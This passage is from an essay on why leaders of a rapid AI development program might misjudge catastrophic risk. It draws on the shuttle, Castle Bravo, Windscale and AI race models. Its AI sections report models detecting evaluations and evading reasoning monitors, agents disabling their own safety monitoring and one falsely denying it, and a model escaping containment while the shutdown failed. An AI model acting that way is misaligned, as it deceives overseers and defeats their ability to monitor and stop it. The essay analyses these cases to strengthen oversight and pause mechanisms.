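The space shuttle comes close to testing premise 5, because we can now compare its builders' forecasts of failure with what happened. After the loss of Challenger, Richard Feynman collected estimates of the chance that a flight would destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports figures of about 1 in 100 from working engineers and as low as 1 in 100,000 from managers. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

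NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about one in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate was roughly right, even though NASA made the shuttle safer after the first accident.

Random error is a poor explanation for the managers' figure, because the two estimates differ by almost seven units in log-odds. Honest judges with errors of about one unit, as in the example of the five parties, would normally differ by far less. Feynman did not settle whether the managers believed their number or used it to reassure others, but their defense of it looks like motivated reasoning. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that careful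 selection and inspection might bring this below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

He also asked about the main engines alone. An independent consultant put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. So engineers did not always give cautious estimates, and the consultant, who had the least at stake, gave the highest one. That estimate was probably too high. No shuttle was ever lost to an engine failure, and if the risk had been 1.5% per flight, the chance of 135 flights without such a loss would have been only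 13%.

NASA's handling of cracks in the engines' turbine blades shows how people can reach a comfortable answer without inventing data. NASA's original rule allowed a part to run for a certain time only if two samples had each lasted twice as long without failing. When blades in the fuel pump began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that time the limit. Defenders of the limit cited a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. But two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Eventually only a complete break, not a crack, counted as a failure. Feynman allowed that the blades might be safe, since cracks may grow slowly, but nobody knew that they always did.

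### Castle Bravo and the missing reaction

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. About 40% of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would feed the fusion reaction. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they assumed was inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, which produced extra tritium, a fusion fuel.

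The designers' model left out the lithium-7 reaction entirely, which is a different error from giving it too low a probability. Measuring the lithium-6 more precisely or repeating the calculation would only have made them more confident in the wrong answer. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that the same omission spoiled the prediction for a later test, Castle Romeo, which produced 11 megatons, about three times the expected yield. Optimism does not explain the mistake, because the designers wanted powerful bombs and underestimated the yield.

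Contrary to the usual story, the official history *Castle Bravo* (2013) reports that the 15-megaton yield fell within the upper limit that the scientists running the test had requested from the designers for safety planning. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion. This may have saved their crews, although nobody had foreseen what would make the bomb so powerful.

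The planners' fallout model failed more badly. They assumed that most of the radioactive debris would either fall close to the test site or stay in the stratosphere until it was no longer dangerous. Because they had little data on explosions of this kind, they added margins by allowing for 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6, counting smaller particles than before, and widening the danger zone on each side. But they based all these calculations on a column of debris 15 miles across. The actual cloud spread to about 100 miles and dropped coarse radioactive particles on inhabited atolls more than 100 miles from the explosion.

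According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, about 665 islanders received too much radiation and one crew member of a Japanese fishing boat died. It attributes this harm to the bomb's unexpected yield. The official history is more convincing because it compares Bravo with a 7-megaton test in the same series that produced a cloud not much smaller. It concludes that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the planned yield.

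A sprint could make the same kind of mistake by listing the ways a model might escape and adding a safety margin for each, but leaving out the way it actually escapes.

### When the calculation is less reliable than its answer

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo to make a general point about very small risks. A safety report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers need the probability whether or not the argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

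P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose the report looks excellent, so the chance that its argument is flawed is only one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is about

0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The real risk is a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the theory, in its application to the case, or in the arithmetic. The wartime calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere could have gone wrong in any of these ways.

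The chance that a safety argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a flaw in the safety argument for a particle collider in New York. Physicists had argued that the collider was safe partly because natural collisions in space had never destroyed the earth. Five years after it started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to observe the other outcome. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw in a safety argument does not mean that the danger is real. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist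 who had analyzed the risk of black holes at a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, although nobody has a record of sound arguments that could support such a number.

The chance of a flawed argument is surely higher for advanced AI than for physics, because AI developers have no theory comparable to those physicists use. Suppose a sprint's safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the case is unsound and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then about 1%, and lowering the calculated risk to 1 in a million would barely change it. Now suppose the program adds a second safety case that rests on different assumptions and is equally likely to be unsound. If the flaws in the two cases are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1%, and the total risk falls to roughly 0.1%.

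Allowing for model error can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but it can hardly lower an estimate of one in a billion. For the same reason, the argument adds little when the stated risk is already high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Model error is therefore a good reply to officials who say that a sprint is almost certainly safe, but not to leaders who admit a risk of 10% and continue.

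### Programs that feared too much

The same person can overestimate one danger of a program and underestimate another. Before Castle Bravo, the test force's weather officer, Commander Pate, suggested that a large hydrogen bomb might set off a typhoon. Scientists pointed out that an ordinary thunderstorm releases far more energy than a bomb, and a study of the Castle tests found no significant effect on the weather. Pate was also among the strongest believers that fallout would stay in the stratosphere, so he wanted to relax the rules about wind direction.

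The program treated his two ideas differently. His superiors withdrew the alarming report and ordered a special study of the weather. They prudently refused to relax the wind rules, but they still regarded fallout from the stratosphere as mostly an academic question. One case cannot establish a pattern, but it suggests checking whether a sprint holds reassuring claims to the same standard of proof as alarming ones.

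Ord and colleagues expect protesters to be biased toward finding danger, just as advocates are biased toward finding safety. A sprint's leaders could fairly reject an outside estimate if critics had chosen every assumption in it to make the risk look large.

Urgency can also be justified. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left Los Alamos, realized in 1939 that splitting uranium might lead to an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because Germany was probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom et al., his decision to confide in colleagues set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. But his decision is hard to fault given what he knew, since waiting for certainty could have left Hitler with the only bomb. The clearer mistake came later, when the Manhattan Project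 continued at full speed after its original justification had gone. A sprint's leaders could guard against this by setting dates in advance when they must show again that the rival is close.

Haste does not explain every accident. American scientists hurried to design a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, but *Castle Bravo* notes that the device was ready before March 1. The weather had been somewhat better on the two preceding days, but the team waited because its orders set March 1 as the earliest test date.

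### What a sprint could compare itself with

The standard remedy for the planning fallacy is reference class forecasting. Forecasters choose a group of similar past projects, find their outcomes, and place the new project within that range. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes this as moving the best guess toward the group's average and widening the range of uncertainty to match the group's.

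Nobody has built an AI that exceeds humans at most cognitive work, which makes the method harder to apply. But people often say that their project is unlike any other, as NASA did when it set aside the record of uncrewed rockets. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) cites research in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than other managers. The American Planning Association recommends the method particularly for one-off projects such as stadiums and museums, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). An AI sprint would be a much bigger departure from the past than a stadium, so no single group of past projects would be enough, but several could each supply part of the answer.

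| Reference class | What it could help estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Large public projects | How far the schedule will slip | The risk of accidents |
| New rockets | How often a new machine fails in early use | Whether people can contain the failure |
| Safety arguments for other new technologies | The chance that the program's own safety case is flawed | The harm if it is flawed |
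| The program's smaller failures | Whether its staff forecast trouble accurately | Dangers that appear only in more capable models |

Safety arguments seem the most useful reference class, because they supply a figure for P(not *A*) even though nobody has built a comparable system. Engineers and physicists have written many, and later events or reviewers have shown some to be wrong. The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails would still be a matter of judgment, but the program could at least state that judgment instead of leaving the chance at zero.

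A sprint could test its forecasters quickly against its own smaller failures. Each month, staff could predict how many times an agent would leave its test environment or use a password without permission. If they predicted two incidents and nine occurred, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because independent incidents that averaged two a month would reach nine or more in only about one month in 4,000. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence that the forecasters were reliable, since a model that behaved well only while watched would produce the same record.

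People who choose the reference class for a risk estimate can pick one that gives the result they want. NASA's officials rejected the history of uncrewed rockets as a guide to risk, but in the same argument appealed to the historical success of crewed flights. A sprint's leaders could similarly compare their project only with AI models that had caused no serious harm. Reviewers outside the program should therefore choose the reference classes before anyone has calculated the risk each one implies.

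## The belief that the system can be controlled or stopped

The leaders of a sprint could forecast trouble accurately and still underweight the risk if they assumed that somebody would notice the trouble and stop it in time. They would accept that a model might misbehave but expect to intervene before the damage became irreversible, whereas an optimist thinks the model will probably not misbehave. Accidents tend to correct the optimist, but an accident that ends well can strengthen the belief in control, because somebody did intervene.

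The belief combines four assumptions:

1. The danger will show. Something visible will go wrong while there is still time to act.
2. The instruments will report it. Sensors, logs or monitoring software will pick up the problem, and people will read them correctly.
3. Someone will have the authority to stop the work, and will use it despite the schedule.
4. Stopping will work. The order will take effect, and it will end the danger as well as the task.

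A program needs all four. If each has a 90% chance of holding when the ones before it have held, the chance that all four hold is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

Suppose the leaders admit a 30% chance that a model will start something catastrophic. They believe they would stop it 95% of the time, so they put the risk of catastrophe at 1.5%. If they would actually stop it only 66% of the time, the risk is about 10%. In the earlier example, where going ahead made sense only if the risk was below 5%, this error alone would change the decision. A perfect off switch would not help much. The other three assumptions would each still have only a 90% chance of holding, so the risk would be about 8%.

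### Experiments on the illusion of control

Psychologist Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) provided the best-known evidence that people overrate their control. In one experiment, office workers bought $1 tickets in a lottery with a $50 prize. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When Langer later asked what they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another experiment, students bet on who would draw the higher card, and they bet more against a nervous, awkward opponent than against a confident one. Langer concluded that people treat chance as skill when a situation has the usual features of skill, such as choice or competition.

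Ellen Langer and Jane Roth had students guess the results of coin tosses, and secretly fixed the results so that every student got the same number right. Students who did well at the start rated their own ability to predict the tosses higher than those who did well at the end did. The leaders of a program that had caught its first few problems easily might make a similar mistake.

Later researchers have found weaknesses in this work. A selling price is an indirect measure of belief, since people may hate the thought of selling a winning ticket they had picked themselves. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that choosing rarely made people feel likelier to win unless it actually improved their chances. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) pointed out that most earlier experiments had given people almost no control, so any error was likely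 to be an overestimate. In their own experiments, people who had a lot of control tended to underestimate it.

The lottery results are therefore weak evidence that engineers, who control most of what they build, generally overrate their control. Gino and colleagues' finding suggests a narrower worry, that people may overrate their control most where they have the least. In a sprint, that would be their control over the newest models.

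### The Windscale fire

In October 1957, a fire at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, tested all four assumptions in a hurried and secret weapons program. The site's two reactors, called piles, made plutonium for British bombs. Each was a block of graphite with horizontal channels for cartridges of uranium sealed in aluminum. Fans blew air through the channels and up a 400-foot chimney. The designers had considered cooling the piles with water, but they feared that a reactor would run out of control if it lost its water. Water cooling would also have required building at the only suitable British site, which might have delayed the project by two years.

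By the mid-1950s the government wanted a hydrogen bomb, and it feared that a ban on nuclear tests might take effect from 1958. It had no time to build a new reactor to make the tritium the bomb required, so workers loaded Pile 1 with enriched uranium and a lithium-magnesium alloy that produces tritium, both of which burn easily. After the first hydrogen bomb test failed, the government chose a different design that needed five times as much tritium. To produce it quickly, the program trimmed the cooling fins on the cartridges so that they ran hotter, and enlarged the space inside to hold more material. Technical staff warned about the new materials and the smaller fins, but their superiors dismissed the warnings. The first production run went well, so officials assumed that the heat was not a serious problem.

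The operators at Windscale saw signs of danger but mistook them for familiar events. Graphite stores energy when neutrons strike it and can release that energy as a sudden burst of heat. To prevent this, the operators periodically heated the core to let the energy out gradually. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) describes this procedure, called a Wigner release, as routine. They had done it eight times before starting the ninth on October 7, when temperatures fell in every channel but one. They concluded that most of the energy was still in the graphite and heated the core again the next day. This time the temperature rose throughout, and the release seemed to have worked. On October 10, detectors in the chimney picked up radioactivity. The operators assumed that a cartridge had burst, as cartridges had before, but this one had also caught fire.

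The thermometers were in the wrong places because engineers had positioned them for the original fuel, and the new cartridges had moved the hottest parts of the core. A remote scanner that might have shown what was happening had jammed. The fire had been burning for almost 48 hours when two men in protective clothing pulled out a plug and saw red-hot fuel.

A program can have excellent emergency command but no one with the power to refuse an order that causes an emergency. During the fire, Tom Tuohy, a manager at the site, took charge, climbed the reactor building repeatedly to look at the flames, and made risky decisions quickly. Before the fire, some of the technical staff had objected to the new fuel, but none of them had been able to stop its production.

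Stopping the fire took five attempts. The operators first ran the cooling fans faster, which fed the flames. They tried to push the burning cartridges out of the channels with scaffolding poles, but the cartridges would not move. Carbon dioxide had no effect. They then used water, despite the risk of a hydrogen explosion, but it did not put the fire out. Finally Tuohy sent almost everyone out of the building and shut off the air, and the flames died down. The operators were brave and resourceful, but they were improvising and did not know beforehand whether any of these methods would work.

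The most useful safeguard was a set of chimney filters, which reduced the fallout but did nothing to detect or stop the fire. While the piles were under construction, the physicist Terence Price had suggested that a broken cartridge might burn and send radioactive dust up the chimney. He proposed filters, but the others at the meeting thought the problem too difficult, and the minutes omitted it. Sir John Cockcroft, who led the project team, ordered filters anyway. Work on the chimneys had already begun, so builders had to put the filters at the top, and engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies". Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* estimates that they trapped about 90% of the radioactive material, while another estimate is 95% of the dust. Without them, roughly 10 to 20 times as much dust would have escaped. Even so, Nuclear Engineering International describes two major releases that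 got past the filters. Authorities banned milk from 17 farms, and later from an area of about 200 square miles.

Sir William Penney finished an inquiry on October 26. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had the report heavily censored because he feared that the truth would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States. The official cause was "an error of judgment" by the people who had fought the fire. Penney had also criticized technical and organizational failings, but the public could not read his full report until January 1988.

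Windscale was not a catastrophic accident. A government estimate in 1988 put the eventual deaths from cancer at about 100, and later studies of people in the area have not found the increase that such estimates predict. Haste was only part of the cause, because a slower program with the same design would still have had to release energy from the graphite. But the deadline does explain the flammable materials and the smaller fins. The smaller fins made a fire more likely and also less likely to be noticed, because they helped make the old thermometer positions wrong.

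### Whether danger from a model will show

The first assumption holds in AI only if a dangerous model behaves differently from a safe one while people are watching. Hastings-Woodhouse notes evidence that models can tell testing from real use. A model could then hide an ability or a goal until testing was over. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), shows more signs than before that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

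A model that recognizes a test may behave just as well when it thinks nobody is testing it, but recognition makes a good test result less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 3%. If the dangerous model recognizes the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. Repeating the test would add little information, because the same model would probably recognize it again.

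The second assumption has a further problem that did not arise at Windscale, where the fire could not move the thermometers. An AI agent may have access to the software that monitors it. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

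The disclosure shows that agents can interfere with monitoring in practice. It is not evidence that they were trying to escape control, and OpenAI did find out about both cases. How reassuring that is depends on how many cases it missed. An agent's own explanation of its actions cannot be taken as proof if agents sometimes give false ones. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but research cited by Fortune (2026), including some by Anthropic, shows that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

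### OpenAI's pause and its new halt system

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced new rules in August 2026 that address the third and fourth assumptions. According to Fortune, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test. Like SUBSAFE, this rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

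An incident on September 20 tested the arrangements. An internal research model was supposed to answer questions using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the August rule applied to this run, staff should have paused it within 45 minutes of the model getting out, so they were about two hours late.

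The first two assumptions held that day, and the last two failed for a while. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the successful attempt, but the safety case would also have needed to assume that somebody would act on the alert.

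OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with software tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tried to break the system again. It also decided to discard the model involved and start a new training run. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed 11 days after the incident, on October 1. The pause is real evidence that a leading company can stop its most important work while rivals continue, but weaker evidence that it could do so for several months or before anything has visibly gone wrong. The model was also looking for an answer to a research question, so the incident does not show whether staff could have stopped a model that was trying to avoid being stopped.

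In November, OpenAI introduced a central system for tracking and stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is built to stop output if it goes down itself. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) links the system to an earlier alert that had not led to the expected stop.

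Stopping output when the control system fails is good design, because a broken control leaves the model idle instead of unsupervised. But the 35-second halt begins only after someone decides to act. If an alert takes 15 minutes and staff use all 30 minutes that the August rule allows, the whole response takes about 46 minutes, and the halt accounts for just over 1% of it. Speeding up the decision would therefore help much more than speeding up the halt. The system also could not stop a copy of a model outside OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

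Anthropic's experience that summer suggests how quickly confidence in safeguards can change. In August, the company argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Fortune published *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause counts in Anthropic's favor, since a company that corrects itself in two weeks is safer than one that defends its earlier statement. In a sprint, however, such a correction might come too late.

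### Racing first and pausing at the critical moment

Some supporters of a sprint accept most of these problems and propose to deal with them later. The program would race until it had a large lead, then use that lead to pause when the models became truly dangerous. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) places this critical period between human-level and superintelligent AI, when the risk to humanity begins and safety work is especially valuable. The plan requires leaders to recognize that the period has begun and to stop when they are close to the program's goal.

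Money already spent makes stopping a project harder. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that could spend a last $1 million on a plane, although a rival was already selling a better one. 85% would spend the money if the company had already put $9 million into the project, but only 17% would if it had spent nothing.

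Even rational leaders would be less willing to stop a project late than early. Suppose finishing is worth 50 units, the whole project costs 40, and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage. At the start, the net benefit is 10, so the highest acceptable risk is 10/1,000, or 1%. After the program has spent 35 units, finishing costs only 5 more, so the highest acceptable risk rises to 45/1,000, or 4.5%. Leaders who discovered a 2% risk at the start would cancel the project, but if they discovered it near the end, they would continue. Continuing would be rational by then, so their mistake would have been to start the project believing that they would stop for such a risk.

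When a project has a rival, its leaders can't be sure they would still be ahead after a pause. If they think they are six months ahead, but such estimates are typically off by three months, there is about a 25% chance that a four-month pause would use up the whole lead. The rival might also speed up during the pause. Forethought adds that a government that justified the project as a way to beat China might find slowing down harder to defend politically, even with a larger lead.

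Unclear thresholds give everyone a reason to wait a little longer before stopping. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse found that AI companies had promised to halt at certain dangerous capabilities but often had not defined them. Anthropic had not yet specified the abilities that would put a model in its next risk category, although it expected to reach that category within two years. Its policy also let it lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it. A single government project could set one standard without worrying about domestic competitors, but it would still have foreign ones. When the warning came, its staff might have to argue about where the threshold was as the deadline approached.

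Better safety documentation could help define the line. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI says that no frontier training run using reinforcement learning should continue without structured safety documentation. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it may be impossible to make a watertight case for a very advanced model by the time somebody can train it, so pauses will probably be necessary. If she is right, a sprint's leaders should plan on a long pause from the beginning, and account for the delay when they decide whether to race.

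### How a pause could work

A larger lead does give a program more time, and this is the best argument for racing first. A program two years ahead could stop for six months with little fear of losing, while one two months ahead could not. Forethought suggests that faster American progress could reduce racing by making the lead large enough to slow down later. But it also warns that putting all American work into one project might prompt China to speed up, so the lead might stay the same or shrink. The extra time helps only if the program gains it faster than the danger grows and its leaders then use it.

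Tested stop mechanisms can also work. Hastings-Woodhouse points to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can trigger an automatic stop over a threat to quality or safety. She proposes a similar emergency pause for technical staff, with longer halts requiring approval from more senior people. Officials would take turns carrying out pause requests, and the official on duty would have no contact with the model, so that it could not manipulate them.

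An AI program could practice these stops far more often than a reactor crew could practice fighting a fire. If every surprise drill succeeded, 59 drills would be enough to rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 would rule out a rate above 1%. At one drill a day, 299 drills would take less than a year. Drills would probably have exposed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown. They would provide little evidence about whether a model that resisted being stopped could be shut down, and none about whether leaders would accept a pause that delayed the program by months.

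Commitments made in advance address that last problem, provided that the leaders cannot waive them when they become inconvenient, as NASA's booster manager waived his own launch constraint. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes fixed checkpoints before and after the main stage of training, before any internal use, and before each expansion of a model's permissions. At each checkpoint, work would stop unless a supermajority of her expert board voted to continue. OpenAI has said in a policy statement that it will support international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

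A program could also schedule a pause of fixed length after every large increase in capability, whether or not anyone had seen a problem. Nobody would then have to recognize the critical moment as it happened. The leaders would have to include the months spent paused in the original schedule. If they would not start the project on that schedule, they should not count on the pauses when they estimate the project's risk.

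## Misjudged risk, race pressure and the decision to leave a treaty

Leaders might accurately judge both the danger and their power to stop it, and still race because they expect a rival to win otherwise. This is the main alternative to the argument that they misjudge the risk. If it is right, better risk estimates would do little to change their decision, but an agreement with the rival might change it.

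### People who expect disaster and keep working

Some of the people who build AI publicly give high odds of disaster and keep building it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but stays at Anthropic, which he has written has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Marks says companies build anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Company heads give similar odds. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks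 containment* (2026).

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Hubinger's estimate covers AI from every developer, so someone who thinks having a careful company in the race lowers the risk from 12% to 10% can stay without adding to the danger. Critics also suspect the companies of exaggerating the risk to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favors them.

People can also say a risk is high but give it little weight. Sam Altman signed a public warning about extinction in 2023. Yet according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he described the attack on Hugging Face as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. If he had already given the danger its full weight, one incident that harmed few people should have moved him less.

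Leaders' actions are better evidence than the odds they quote of whether they have misjudged the risk or accepted it knowingly. Leaders who accept it knowingly would stop if they could verify that the rival had stopped. They would also take every precaution that costs money but no time, and predict their smaller failures accurately. Leaders who misjudge the risk would skip such precautions and be surprised by incidents, and new evidence of danger would slow them down even if the rival kept going.

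So far the evidence is mixed on whether AI developers take risks knowingly or misjudge them. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking Washington to back an international way of slowing AI development, because no company could slow down alone without falling behind. That looks like knowing risk-taking, but signing a petition is easy, and accepting inspections would be stronger evidence. OpenAI had let many research workloads share one credential, which looks more like misjudgment, although fixing it would have taken engineers' time.

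An experiment supports the idea that competition can produce unsafe choices by itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is very different from a government decision, but the result suggests that teaching leaders about the risk would not be enough to prevent unsafe choices if they thought they were losing.

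### A race in which everyone knows the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known mathematical model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

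A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

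(*ε*/*µ*) × *s* × *e* = *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this value is greater than 1, every team chooses full safety. More enmity makes winning more valuable, so teams take more risk. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less reason to worry that its own AI will be the one that fails.

Information can increase the risk of disaster. Teams that know they are weak cut safety to compensate. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team wins, but it has to cut safety enough to discourage the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by *Δ* and has a safety level of *s* (its chance of avoiding disaster), the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ* to overtake it. That is worthwhile only if *s* − *Δ* is more than the (1 − *e*)*s* the runner-up can expect from losing, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The highest safety level the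 leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore *Δ*/*e*. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, that level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2, meaning that the range of capabilities is twice as wide as the range of safety levels:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
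|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The order of risk in the last two columns can reverse. For example, if *µ* is 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 56% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, but a 42% chance when each also knows the other's.

The percentages describe the model and are not a forecast for AI. Armstrong and his coauthors assume that the best score wins for certain, that each team chooses its safety level once, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. They also assume that every team knows exactly how risky its own AI is, so the model shows that a race can be extremely dangerous even if no team misjudges anything.

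### What happens when the assumptions change

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which a better score improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. A lead helps more when the race is more decisive. In the paper's formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and an 88% chance when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, except in highly decisive races, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. The warning about too much information therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the best team always wins.

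The first model also leaves open whether a big enough disaster would frighten states into restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries either accelerate or keep to a safer baseline. If either one accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*. Finishing first is worth *A* and finishing second is worth *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays if

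(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If first place is worth 100 more than second and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 20. When both countries believe the cost is below 20, each does better by accelerating whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up worse off than if both had held back. When they believe the cost is above 20, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. The race is stable because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear the cost whether or not it accelerates too.

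*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) focuses on this last situation. Both the state that deploys AGI first and the state that waits suffer the full harm if it goes wrong. The expected harm therefore cancels out when a state compares deploying with waiting, so a larger catastrophe does not deter either state. In an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the setback hits only the player who cuts corners, which gives that player a reason to be careful.

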